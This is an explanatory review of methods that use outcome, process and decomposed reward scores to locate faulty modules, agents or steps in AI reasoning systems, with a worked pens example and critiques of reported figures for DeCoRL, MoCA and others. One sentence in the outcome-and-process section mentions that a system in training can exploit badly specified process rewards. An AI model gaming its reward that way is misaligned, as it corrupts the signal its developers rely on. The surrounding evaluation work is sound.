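# Using reward signals to locate faulty components in AI reasoning systems, and how the results are validated

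## Components, rewards and the scores given to a diagnosis

Many AI systems that answer questions or solve problems consist of several parts, and when the final answer is wrong, someone has to work out which part caused the error. Researchers call this task fault localisation or failure attribution. One family of methods uses reward scores, which are a trained model's numerical estimates of the quality of all or part of a system's output. Developers already compute these scores in large numbers to train language models. If a low score on one part also showed where the fault lay, diagnosis would take little extra work.

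*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) studies a rail-inspection system made of several neural networks. It points out that an end-to-end test detects a failure without tracing it to a component, while tests of each component alone miss faults that arise only when components interact.

A component is any part of the system that a diagnosis can blame separately. It can be a module, an agent or a step. A module is a part with a fixed job. In *DeCoRL*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a reasoning system from nine modules, including one that breaks the problem into pieces, one that does the arithmetic and one that assembles the solution. An agent is a language model with a role and tools that takes turns with other agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. One of these, Magentic-One, has five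 agents, including one that operates a web browser and one that navigates local files. A step is a single piece of written reasoning, such as one line of a worked solution. An agent usually takes many steps, so a diagnosis can name the right agent without identifying the right step.

### Failure and fault

A pipeline might have four modules. A parser turns a question into a list of quantities and operations, a retriever looks up any fact the question leaves out, a calculator does the arithmetic, and an integrator writes the answer. Given the question "12 boxes of 8 pens, 30 pens returned, how many remain?", the parser records the boxes and the pens but drops the return. The retriever has nothing to look up. The calculator receives 12 × 8 and correctly computes 96. The integrator outputs that 96 pens remain, but the right answer is 96 − 30 = 66.

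The failure is the wrong final result, 96, and the fault is the parser's omission. These terms come from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. Roughly, a fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure occurs when that state affects what someone outside the system can observe. For AI reasoning, it is simpler to merge the first two and define a fault as the error in a component that led to the failure. A mistake that does no harm is then not a fault. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow that a run may contain several mistakes, only some of which make it fail.

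In the pens case, nothing looks wrong until the last line. There are 12 boxes of 8 pens, and 12 × 8 is 96. A checker that reads forward, comparing each output with the question and with what came before, finds little wrong until "96 pens remain", so it attributes the error to the integrator. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this as a gap between where an error enters and where it becomes observable. Their verifier checks each step against what precedes it and against the step that follows. These checks find only where the error becomes observable, so a further stage has to compare candidate steps to find its origin. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point where the error shows the "final failure symptom" and distinguishes it from the agent and step responsible.

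Researchers disagree about which step to call the fault when there are several candidates. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. In the pens example, both definitions identify the parser, provided the later modules receive only its output.

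### Outcome and process rewards

A reward model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define it, is a function with trained parameters that takes a problem, the reasoning offered for it and sometimes extra material such as a reference answer, and usually returns a single number. Write p for the problem and τ₁, …, τₙ for the steps of the reasoning. An outcome reward model gives one score to the complete response,

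r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ),

while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step in the light of those before it,

rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ).

The simplest outcome reward needs no trained model. A program compares 96 with 66 and returns 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but sparse, since they do not show which step caused the result. Process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect, and a system in training can exploit them more easily if their designers specify them badly.

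In the pens example, the whole pipeline receives the 0, so the calculator is penalized as much as the parser, even though only the parser made an error. Gao and colleagues start from the complaint that a single undifferentiated reward hides what each step contributed and makes errors very hard to diagnose. Scoring the four components separately would ideally give the parser the lowest score.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a set of grade-school word problems named GSM8K. Without a reward model, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. The difference in reasoning was larger. A model trained only against final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of the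 problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step-level rewards. Those two figures are noisy (the ranges run from 2.1 to 22.8 and from 0.5 to 7.1, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object), but they show that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, which checking only the final answer would not detect.

The meaning of a low process reward is less obvious. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, then labelled that step and every later one incorrect. Liu and colleagues explain that other labels represent either a step's local correctness or its expected contribution to the final answer. The calculator's 96 is locally correct, but it comes after a mistake, and the pipeline is very unlikely to reach 66 from there. A reward model trained on first-mistake labels or expected-contribution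 labels could therefore reasonably give the calculator a low score for a correct calculation.

So there are two questions about any diagnosis of this sort. Does the reward point to the fault? And how would anyone know?

### Accuracy, precision and recall

To answer the second question, researchers need a reference label (the fault location they treat as correct) and a way to count how often the diagnosis matches it. Suppose the pens pipeline has failed on 100 different questions, each failure has a reference label, and a reward-based method has identified one module as faulty for each failure. The counts below are invented.

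| Module at fault (reference label) | Parser blamed | Retriever blamed | Calculator blamed | Integrator blamed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 36 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 60 |
| Retriever | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Calculator | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Integrator | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 12 | 38 | 100 |

Localisation accuracy is the share of failures in which the blamed module matches the label:

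accuracy = correct diagnoses / all failures = (36 + 7 + 8 + 17) / 100 = 68%.

Precision and recall look at one module at a time:

precision = times the module is rightly blamed / times it is blamed

recall = times the module is rightly blamed / times it is at fault.

For the parser, precision is 36/40, or 90%, and recall is 36/60, or 60%. For the integrator, precision is 17/38, about 45%, and recall is 17/20, or 85%. An engineer should therefore act on a diagnosis that points to the parser, but one that points to the integrator is wrong more often than not. The accuracy of 68% doesn't show this difference. The wrong integrator diagnoses are mostly cases like the pens, where the parser made the error and the integrator only passed it on.

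If a method blames exactly one module in every failure, precision pooled over all modules equals accuracy, because both divide the number of correct diagnoses by the number of failures. Gao and colleagues report a localisation accuracy of 84.0% for DeCoRL and a precision of 89.3% in identifying the faulty module. The two figures could differ this much if the system named no module in 6 of every 100 failures and was right in 84 of the other 94, or if the precision was averaged over modules. But they describe the 89.3% as the share of all errors correctly attributed to specific modules, which is a description of accuracy.

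Real failures can also involve more than one faulty component. *ASCon* (2026) represents the reference label as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. Precision and recall must be reported together for such labels, because a method that marks all four modules as faulty every time has perfect recall but doesn't help locate the fault.

### What guessing would score

In the table, 60 of the 100 faults lie in the parser, so always blaming the parser scores 60%. The 68% is only eight points higher, and comparing it with a random pick among four modules (25%) would greatly overstate the result. Always blaming the parser gives a recall of zero for the other three modules, which is another reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

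Looser scoring rules need their own baselines. Under top-k scoring, a diagnosis counts as correct if the labelled component is among the k candidates it lists. Wang and colleagues use such a shortlist inside their verifier. Suppose the second choice is correct in 20 of the 32 misses, giving a top-2 accuracy of 88%. Always listing the parser and the integrator scores 80%. Scoring within n steps accepts any component up to n steps from the labelled one in the pipeline. For the cases in the table, counting immediate neighbours as correct raises the method's score from 68% to 72%, but always blaming the retriever, which sits next to both the parser and the calculator, scores 80%.

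The same problem appears in real data. Zhang and colleagues report how often random guessing succeeds on their failure logs. On the shorter logs, from automatically generated systems, it finds the right agent 29.10% of the time and the right step 19.06%. On the longer logs, from Magentic-One, the figures are 12.00% and 4.16%. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to make the diagnosis. When it was shown each short log all at once, along with the correct answer to the task, it found the right step 12.50% of the time, worse than guessing. When it read the short logs one step at a time without the correct answer, it named the right agent 26.02% of the time, also worse than guessing, although Zhang and colleagues write that every method beats the random baseline at naming agents.

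Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.79% of the shorter logs and 35.71% of the longer ones. Both results are well above chance, but the model was still wrong about half the time or more. The scores on the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 logs, so a lead of three or four points is a difference of one log. The same model named the right agent in 82.14% of the longer logs. Agent accuracy is a coarser measure, as Zheng and colleagues note, because a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong turn.

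Random guessing is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent. With five agents, the one with the most errors must account for at least a fifth of them, so always blaming it would score at least 20%, compared with the 12% they list for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues' near-miss scores on the longer logs also need careful interpretation. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it came within one step of the fault in 12.07% of cases and within five steps in 43.10%. But a window of five steps either side covers 11 steps, and Zheng and colleagues give an average length of 29 steps for these logs. If faults were spread evenly through a log of that length, always choosing the middle step would succeed 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues left the shorter logs out of this test because none has more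 than 10 steps, so choosing step 5 would always come within five steps of the fault.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa builds a correction for guessing into the score itself. It measures how far two raters agree when each sorts the same items into categories. In Cohen's original example, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, the raters were two clinical psychologists and the categories were schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. For a diagnosis of the pipeline the items are failures, the categories are modules, and one of the raters may be the diagnostic method. The formula is

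kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the most that two raters could achieve beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is therefore perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse. To find chance agreement, multiply the two raters' frequencies for each category and add up the products, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out. With four modules that both raters blame equally often, this is 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. If the raters agree on 70% of failures,

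kappa = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

The method in the table agrees with the reference labels almost as often, in 68% of failures, but because the parser is so common there, chance agreement is about 34% and kappa is about 0.52. Always guessing the parser gives 60% agreement with the labels, but chance agreement is also 60%, so kappa is zero, as it should be.

Gao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for DeCoRL as a measure of attribution consistency. How informative this figure is depends on who the two raters were, because the formula treats them alike and two raters who make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

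## The case for scoring each module separately

A pass-or-fail score for the final answer is 0 in every failure, whichever of the four modules in the pens pipeline made the error. To guess which module failed, an engineer with only this score has to rely on how often each one is usually at fault. Separate scores for the four modules can vary from one failure to the next, so they could help locate the fault.

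The more modules a system has, the more often it can fail without any single module looking especially bad, so the need to score each one separately grows. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant for financial advisers whose first version passed each request through separate modules that classified it, filled in its details and routed it. Each module was right 85–90% of the time, but success on tasks with three or more steps fell as low as 62%. If three modules are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed 0.85³ = 61% of the time.

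Liu replaced this pipeline with one agent that calls software tools, and trained it on a reward with several parts. Under a pass-or-fail reward, calling the wrong tool and calling the right tool with malformed parameters both score 0. Liu's correctness reward is the product of three sub-scores: whether the tool names are valid (0 or 1), the share of the required tools that the agent called, and the accuracy of the parameters. An invented tool name makes the product 0, while a valid call with some wrong parameters earns partial credit. The product alone is still a poor guide to the fault, since 0.5 could mean that the agent called half the required tools or that it got half the parameters right. Diagnosing the fault would require the three sub-scores separately.

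### Reward decomposition in reinforcement learning

Researchers were splitting rewards to explain decisions before anyone built pipelines of language models. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues worked with programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Simple annotations in the code divide the overall reward into several meaningful types.

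Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed the idea for agents that estimate the value of each action. For an agent in state s that takes action a,

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where both sums run over the reward types c, and Q is the total future reward that follows the action, with later rewards counting for less. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, subtract the two actions' Q_c values for each type. The result is a list of reasons for and against the choice.

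Juozapaitis and colleagues studied agents in a simulated moon landing. The rewards included penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing, and several shaping rewards, which are extra points that a designer adds to guide learning, for example for staying near the landing pad. They found that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the decisions of agents that had learned to land well, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. In a different agent, they found large positive predictions for reward types that could only be negative. They traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, which could push some predictions slightly above zero early in training. Further updates then amplified the error. This is good evidence that separate rewards can expose a fault that the total would hide. A positive prediction for a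 penalty is plainly wrong, so nobody needs a reference label to recognise it.

The same experiments show how separate scores can mislead. One method trained each Q_c independently, as if the agent would act only to collect that type of reward. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, the resulting agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. In its separate predictions, the gold and the treasure it might still collect both counted toward this move's value, but it collected neither. Two other methods estimated the value of each reward type from how the whole agent would behave. Their predictions came very close to the true values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate exactly because the grid was small.

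All of this work divides rewards by type, not by module. A decomposed reward can show that a lander avoided firing its engine to save fuel, but not that its altitude sensor was wrong. The user studies have a similar scope. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that decomposition helped people identify an agent's priorities. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that explanations of this kind need further steps before anyone can act on them. Using separate rewards to find a faulty module is a different application that needs its own evidence.

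### How DeCoRL rewards its modules

DeCoRL is the most direct attempt to supply that evidence. Besides the modules that break up the problem, calculate and assemble the solution, it has six that extract meaning, add background on the people and things mentioned, check facts, compare style, rate diversity and creativity, and check logical consistency. Each module Mᵢ has its own parameters θᵢ and receives the same context C, which consists of the problem and its constraints:

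Oᵢ = Mᵢ(C; θᵢ).

A fixed function Φ then combines the nine outputs into the full output, O_full = Φ(O₁, …, O₉).

The modules in DeCoRL do not read one another's outputs, so the hard case for diagnosis, in which an error enters at one module and becomes visible at another, largely does not arise. In the pens pipeline, the calculator produced 96 because the parser had dropped the returned pens. In DeCoRL, the calculating module would read the question directly, so the parser's omission could not affect it. High localisation accuracy in DeCoRL would therefore not show that the same rewards can locate faults in a chain of modules.

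Gao and colleagues illustrate the system with an example that does not fit this design. A factory with two machines must make 180 widgets. One sub-step calculates that the faster machine can make 120, leaving 60, and the next sub-step starts from those 60. A module given only the original problem would have to repeat the first calculation to get that number.

One reward model, RM, scores each module in two ways. The local reward is a number between 0 and 1 for the module's output, judged against the problem alone:

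local reward = RM(Oᵢ, C).

The contribution reward compares the full output with a version from which the module's part is missing:

contribution reward = RM(O_full) − RM(O_full without Oᵢ).

The module's reward is a weighted sum of the two,

Rᵢ = α × local reward + β × contribution reward, where α + β = 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full output for the pens question scores 0.40. Without the parser's part it scores 0.35, so the parser's contribution is 0.05. If the parser's local reward is 0.30 and the two scores are weighted equally, its combined reward is 0.175. Without the calculator's part the output scores 0.10, so the calculator's contribution is 0.30, and with a local reward of 0.90 its combined reward is 0.60. The parser correctly receives the lower reward. A local reward can expose an output that is poor in itself, and a contribution reward can expose one that looks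 fine alone but adds nothing to the solution. However, a module can also add little without being at fault.

Contribution rewards, as Gao and colleagues define them, can add up to more than the score of the full output, although Gao and colleagues state that they never do. If removing either of two modules lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, each module has a contribution of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The rewards are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and an engineer should not interpret them as percentages of credit or blame.

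Training has two phases. In the first, the algorithm takes the modules one at a time and freezes the other eight along with the reward model. It draws pairs of outputs for the same problem, one better and one worse, and updates the module to reduce the loss

L(θᵢ) = −E[log σ(γ(ΔRᵢ − η KL))].

Here ΔRᵢ is the reward of the better output minus that of the worse one, KL measures how far the module has moved from a reference version of itself, γ and η are constants, and σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. In the second phase, the algorithm unfreezes all nine modules and trains them together on a single reward, RM(O_full). DeCoRL thus still uses the kind of undifferentiated reward that Gao and colleagues criticise, but supplements it with module rewards.

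Another problem with the printed loss is that ΔRᵢ does not depend on the module's parameters, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset and the reward model is frozen. An update can change only the KL term, and reducing that term just returns the module to its reference version. The code presumably does something else, but nobody could reproduce the training from the formula alone.

Gao and colleagues also don't give the rule that turns nine rewards into a diagnosis, and different rules could blame different modules for the same failure. The obvious rule is to blame the module with the lowest reward. A module that checks style may contribute little to any arithmetic problem, so this rule would blame it for most arithmetic failures. Comparing each module's reward with its usual reward would avoid this.

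### The reported figures

Gao and colleagues compare DeCoRL with a baseline they label "sequential". The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Measure | Sequential | DeCoRL | Improvement as reported | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation accuracy | 61.3% | 84.0% | +22.7% | +22.7 points | +37.0% |
| Faulty-module precision | 41.2% | 89.3% | +48.1% | +48.1 points | +116.7% |
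| Average debugging time | 23.4 min | 7.3 min | −68.8% | −16.1 min | −68.8% |
| Attribution consistency (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.91 | +75.0% | +0.39 | +75.0% |
| False attribution rate | 38.7% | 10.2% | −73.6% | −28.5 points | −73.6% |
| "Diagnostic precision" | 54.1% | 87.6% | +61.9% | +33.5 points | +61.9% |

At face value these gains are large, and an ablation (a test that removes one part of the method) suggests where they come from. Without the contribution reward, localisation accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.9%, below the baseline's 61.3%. On these figures, scoring each module's output in isolation is not enough, and most of the benefit depends on comparing the whole output with and without each module. This is consistent with the grid world, where values that ignored the rest of the agent were misleading.

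However, removing the contribution reward also changes how the modules learn, so the ablation doesn't isolate the reward's effect on diagnosis. Without the reward, DeCoRL's score on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, drops from 80.8 to 76.1. The weaker system presumably fails on different problems, and its faults may be harder to locate. Localisation accuracy also falls to 72.4% when the modules train only jointly, and to 63.7% when they don't use standard output formats.

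In the column of reported improvements, the first two rows give differences in percentage points and the other four give relative changes. The "22.7% improvement in interpretability" in the paper's abstract is therefore a gain of 22.7 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms. The ablation table also mixes units within a column, giving the RM-Bench drop of "4.7%" in points and the other drops as relative changes.

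The figures are also hard to reconcile. DeCoRL's correct diagnoses (84.0%) and false attributions (10.2%) add up to 94.2%, so it may name no module in about 6% of failures, which would also explain its precision of 89.3%. On the same reading, the baseline would name a module in every failure, because its rates of 61.3% and 38.7% add up to 100%. Its precision would then be 61.3%, but the reported figure is 41.2%.

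Averaging precision over modules could produce a figure as low as 41.2%, but Gao and colleagues do not mention averaging. They describe precision as if it were accuracy, and that description also applies to the baseline's 41.2%, so the precision row contradicts the localisation row for both systems. They do not define "diagnostic precision".

The baseline is also unclear. Gao and colleagues call it monolithic, by which they mean a system that generates its whole chain of reasoning as one piece. Such a system has no modules, so a precision of 41.2% "in faulty module identification" has no clear meaning unless they divided its reasoning into parts and matched each part to one of DeCoRL's modules, which they do not describe doing.

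The baseline's name is also confusing, because the ablation table includes a sequential system that scores 84.0%, the same as full DeCoRL, rather than 61.3%. These are probably two different systems. The one in the ablation table takes 1,172 milliseconds per problem and seems to be DeCoRL with its modules running one after another, while the sequential system in the speed comparison takes 1,202. If the modules still read only the original problem, running them in turn should barely affect the diagnosis, which would explain the unchanged score. Gao and colleagues do not test their rewards on a pipeline whose modules read one another's outputs, where help with localisation would be most valuable.

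### Unnamed raters, failures and labels

Gao and colleagues do not say who the raters were, how many failures they examined or where the reference labels came from. The March 2026 AAAI conference version refers readers to an appendix for implementation details but does not include one. The preprint has the same figures and also lacks the appendix.

The number of failures is the least worrying omission. With 100 failures for each system, the margins of error would be about 7 points around 84.0% and 10 points around 61.3%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the 22.7-point gap. The missing information about how the failures were labeled matters much more. The 84.0% would measure diagnostic success if experts examined each failure without seeing the rewards, but it would mostly measure DeCoRL's consistency with itself if the labels came from its own reward model. The kappa of 0.91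 could likewise measure agreement between DeCoRL and a person, between two people, or between two runs of DeCoRL on the same failures.

Gao and colleagues also do not specify which kinds of failure the localisation figures cover. They train on mathematics problems as well as preference data, but the paper's three benchmarks, RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench, test how well a system judges responses. Several of the modules suit that job, such as the one that compares the style of a response with that of the prompt. Errors of judgement would be much harder to label than a wrong sum. When DeCoRL prefers the worse of two responses, even a careful expert might struggle to decide whether the fault lay in the style module, the quality module or the way Φ combined them.

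The drop in debugging time from 23.4 to 7.3 minutes is hard to interpret without knowing who did the debugging, which failures they worked on and whether they already knew the system. With those details, debugging time could have been the most useful figure, because an engineer can check whether a repair works without a reference label for the fault. DeCoRL is a clear proposal for scoring modules separately, and its figures are consistent with the proposal working, but they do not establish that its rewards find real faults.

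### Rewarding perception separately

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, apply separate rewards to perception and reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, reasoning depends on perception. A model that gives the wrong total for a photographed invoice may have misread a number, or read every number correctly and added them wrong. A reward for the final answer penalises both mistakes in the same way, so training can weaken good perception because of bad reasoning.

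Their system, MoCA, instructs the model to write what it sees and what it infers in separately marked blocks. The perception blocks then go through what Wang and colleagues call a blindfolded reasoner test. A text-only language model receives the question and the perception text but not the image. If it reaches the correct answer, the perception reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The total reward for an answer is

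R = outcome reward + 0.3 × perception reward.

For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. When the final answer is wrong, MoCA adjusts this signal for the perception text alone. If a wrong answer has a signal of −0.5, the reasoning text keeps that signal, while the perception text receives −0.4 if it passed the blindfolded test and −0.6 if it failed. Wang and colleagues describe this as routing the blame to the right component, but the adjustment is small, since perception text that passes the test still receives 80% of the penalty.

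They then retrained the model without parts of the method. The first three benchmarks below depend mainly on fine visual detail, and the last three mainly on reasoning.

| Training reward | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | EMMA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 30.9 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Perception reward added, no routing | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 30.5 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
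| Full MoCA | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 31.3 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

Compared with training on the final answer only, full MoCA gains 4.1 to 6.9 points on the visual benchmarks and changes by no more than 0.6 points on the reasoning ones. One would expect this pattern if the perception reward acts on perception. But on V*, 3.4 of the 6.9 points come from adding the perception reward to the total, which applies the same signal to all the text in an answer and does not assign blame to either component.

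A gain in training is weaker evidence that a reward can locate faults than a correct diagnosis is. Training averages over many thousands of examples, so a reward that often identifies the wrong component as faulty can still improve a model if its errors are not too frequent or too systematic. An engineer who repairs one component after one failure cannot rely on this averaging.

MoCA illustrates this tolerance for error because the model improved even though good perception text sometimes received the larger penalty. This happens when the text-only model fails despite sufficient perception text. The perception text then fails the test, and the penalty is reduced only for text that passes. The reduction therefore doesn't protect good perception from these mistakes, as Wang and colleagues argue it does.

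For the financial assistant, Liu found a tool error rate of 15% when multiplying the three correctness sub-scores, 22% when adding them, and 21% with a plain pass-or-fail reward. The sub-scores contain the same information about where a call went wrong whether they are added or multiplied, so the difference between 15% and 22% must come from how they are combined. Training results are therefore a poor measure of how well the sub-scores would locate a fault.

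Wang and colleagues also tested the perception reward more directly. Three human annotators judged whether each of 979 perception texts contained enough information to deduce the correct answer, with the majority verdict as the reference label. The blindfolded test matched this label in 86.3% of cases (kappa 0.707), compared with 65.4% for always answering "sufficient". Because the labels come from people rather than the system, this result is easier to interpret than DeCoRL's. But of the 385 texts that failed the blindfolded test, most annotators judged 90, nearly a quarter, to be sufficient.

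Even this comparison does not measure fault localisation. The sample came from the model's answers in general, not only its wrong ones, and the annotators did not see the images. They judged whether the text was sufficient, and nobody labelled whether perception or reasoning had caused each failure. When an answer contains both a misreading and a reasoning error, MoCA increases the penalty on the perception text and leaves that on the reasoning text unchanged, even if correcting the misreading alone would not have fixed the answer.

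## The case for reading errors from step-by-step rewards

A language model that writes out a whole solution has no modules to score, but a process reward model can score each step. Researchers use two rules to locate the error from these scores. The threshold rule selects the first step whose score falls below a set value. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets this value at 0.5 and treats a solution as correct if no step scores below it. The largest-drop rule selects the step whose score falls furthest below the previous step's.

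The two rules can blame different steps. Suppose a model answers the pens question in five steps, makes its mistake in the third, and receives these invented scores:

| Step | Text | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 12 boxes of 8 pens. | 0.95 | – |
| 2 | 12 × 8 = 96 pens. | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 3 | The 30 returned pens were never among the 96. | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 4 | So there is nothing to subtract. | 0.44 | 0.12 |
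| 5 | 96 pens remain. | 0.30 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the threshold rule blames step 4. The largest drop is at step 3, so the largest-drop rule finds the error. But if step 5 had scored 0.05, the largest drop would have been 0.39, at step 5, and the rule would have blamed the step where the error finally shows. (Rewriting suspect steps and rerunning the rest is another way to separate an error's origin from its symptom.)

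Both rules also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the solution. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 picks step 3 and a threshold of 0.4 picks step 5. For reward models that output a raw score, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chooses the threshold that gives the best result on one of the benchmark's four parts and then reports results on that part too, which inflates those models' scores there. The largest-drop rule needs no threshold, but it depends on the scale of the scores. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is smaller than a fall from 0.90 to 0.55, but on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), it is larger (2.4 compared with 2.0). This rule also selects a step in almost any solution, including correct ones, so it is useful only when someone already knows that the solution failed.

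### Planted errors and the largest drop

The most direct test of the largest-drop rule comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from expert behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic, without labels for individual steps, to give each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of belonging to good reasoning. The token's reward is the log-odds of that probability. The good examples are expert solutions and any model solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are model solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors added.

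To test whether this reward locates errors, Fanconi and colleagues took correctly answered GSM8K problems and planted one error in each solution by swapping an arithmetic operator or changing a number. They then found the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens and counted a hit if it was within 1 or 7 tokens of the planted error. One version of the critic scores every token, and another scores every 15th. The table gives the hit rates, with chance rates in brackets (calculated from their reported gains over chance).

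| Model | Every token, within 1 | Every token, within 7 | Every 15th token, within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

Llama's 65.8% within one token is more impressive than the 86.1% cited in the paper's abstract, because it is more than five times the chance rate. For the 86.1%, chance alone would give 56.0%. All three models beat chance by at least 36 points on the one-token test, which is the strictest, so the reward contains information about where the planted error is.

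All of these figures are for planted errors, and the test favours the critic. The critic's training data included flipped operators and altered numbers, the same kinds of error planted in the test. Such errors also tend to conflict with the text just before them. "12 × 8 = 98" is visibly wrong, while leaving out the returned pens produces no obviously wrong token at the point of the omission. Because Fanconi and colleagues kept the final answer unchanged, the planted errors did not cause a failure, so they were errors but not faults. Planted errors have a known location, but they may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves.

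Fanconi and colleagues show only example solutions for natural errors. In one, the reward stays positive through the valid steps and drops sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". That arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be in applying it to the problem. This is closer to a real reasoning error than a changed digit, and the drop suggests that the critic can detect more than arithmetic errors. However, a few chosen examples can't show how often the largest drop finds a natural error.

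The reward that scored every token was the only one detailed enough to place an error within one token, but it was by far the worst for training Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 38.4% of GSM8K problems correctly after training on it, compared with 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token.

### Where step labels come from

Fanconi and colleagues avoid step labels, but most process reward models learn from them, and mistakes in the labels can cause mistakes in diagnosis. People labelled the roughly 800,000 steps in PRM800K, an early and widely used dataset. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so Math-Shepherd, another early reward model, learned from labels generated by Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling. A language model, known as the completer, continues the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how many of these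 continuations reach the right answer.

With eight continuations, the score of step t is

ĉₜ = (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) / 8.

A common rule then counts a step as correct if ĉₜ > 0, meaning that at least one continuation succeeds. The error is at the first step from which all eight fail. For the five-step pens solution, two completers might produce these invented numbers of successes:

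| Completer | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 (the error) | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The capable completer sometimes goes back and subtracts the returned pens, so steps 3 and 4 count as correct and the rule places the error at step 5, two steps late. The weak completer fails all eight times it continues from step 2, even though that step is correct, so the rule places the error there, one step early.

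Sampling more continuations makes it less likely that a correct step is marked wrong, but more likely that a faulty step is marked correct. If a completer succeeds from a correct step with probability p, all eight continuations fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.4% for p = 0.5 but 43% for p = 0.1. With 32 continuations, the 43% falls to 3%. But if a completer repairs an error 10% of the time, the faulty step will look correct in 57% of cases with eight continuations and in 97% with 32.

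In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied both mistakes in real data. They ran four completers, with eight continuations per step, on the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for which experts had marked the first error. They also estimated how often each completer could solve each problem by having it try 16 times from the beginning. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. For the more capable Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, while for Llama they were spread more evenly. Even on problems a completer usually solved, its labels often missed the exact step. They tended to be late, and small misses were more common than large ones.

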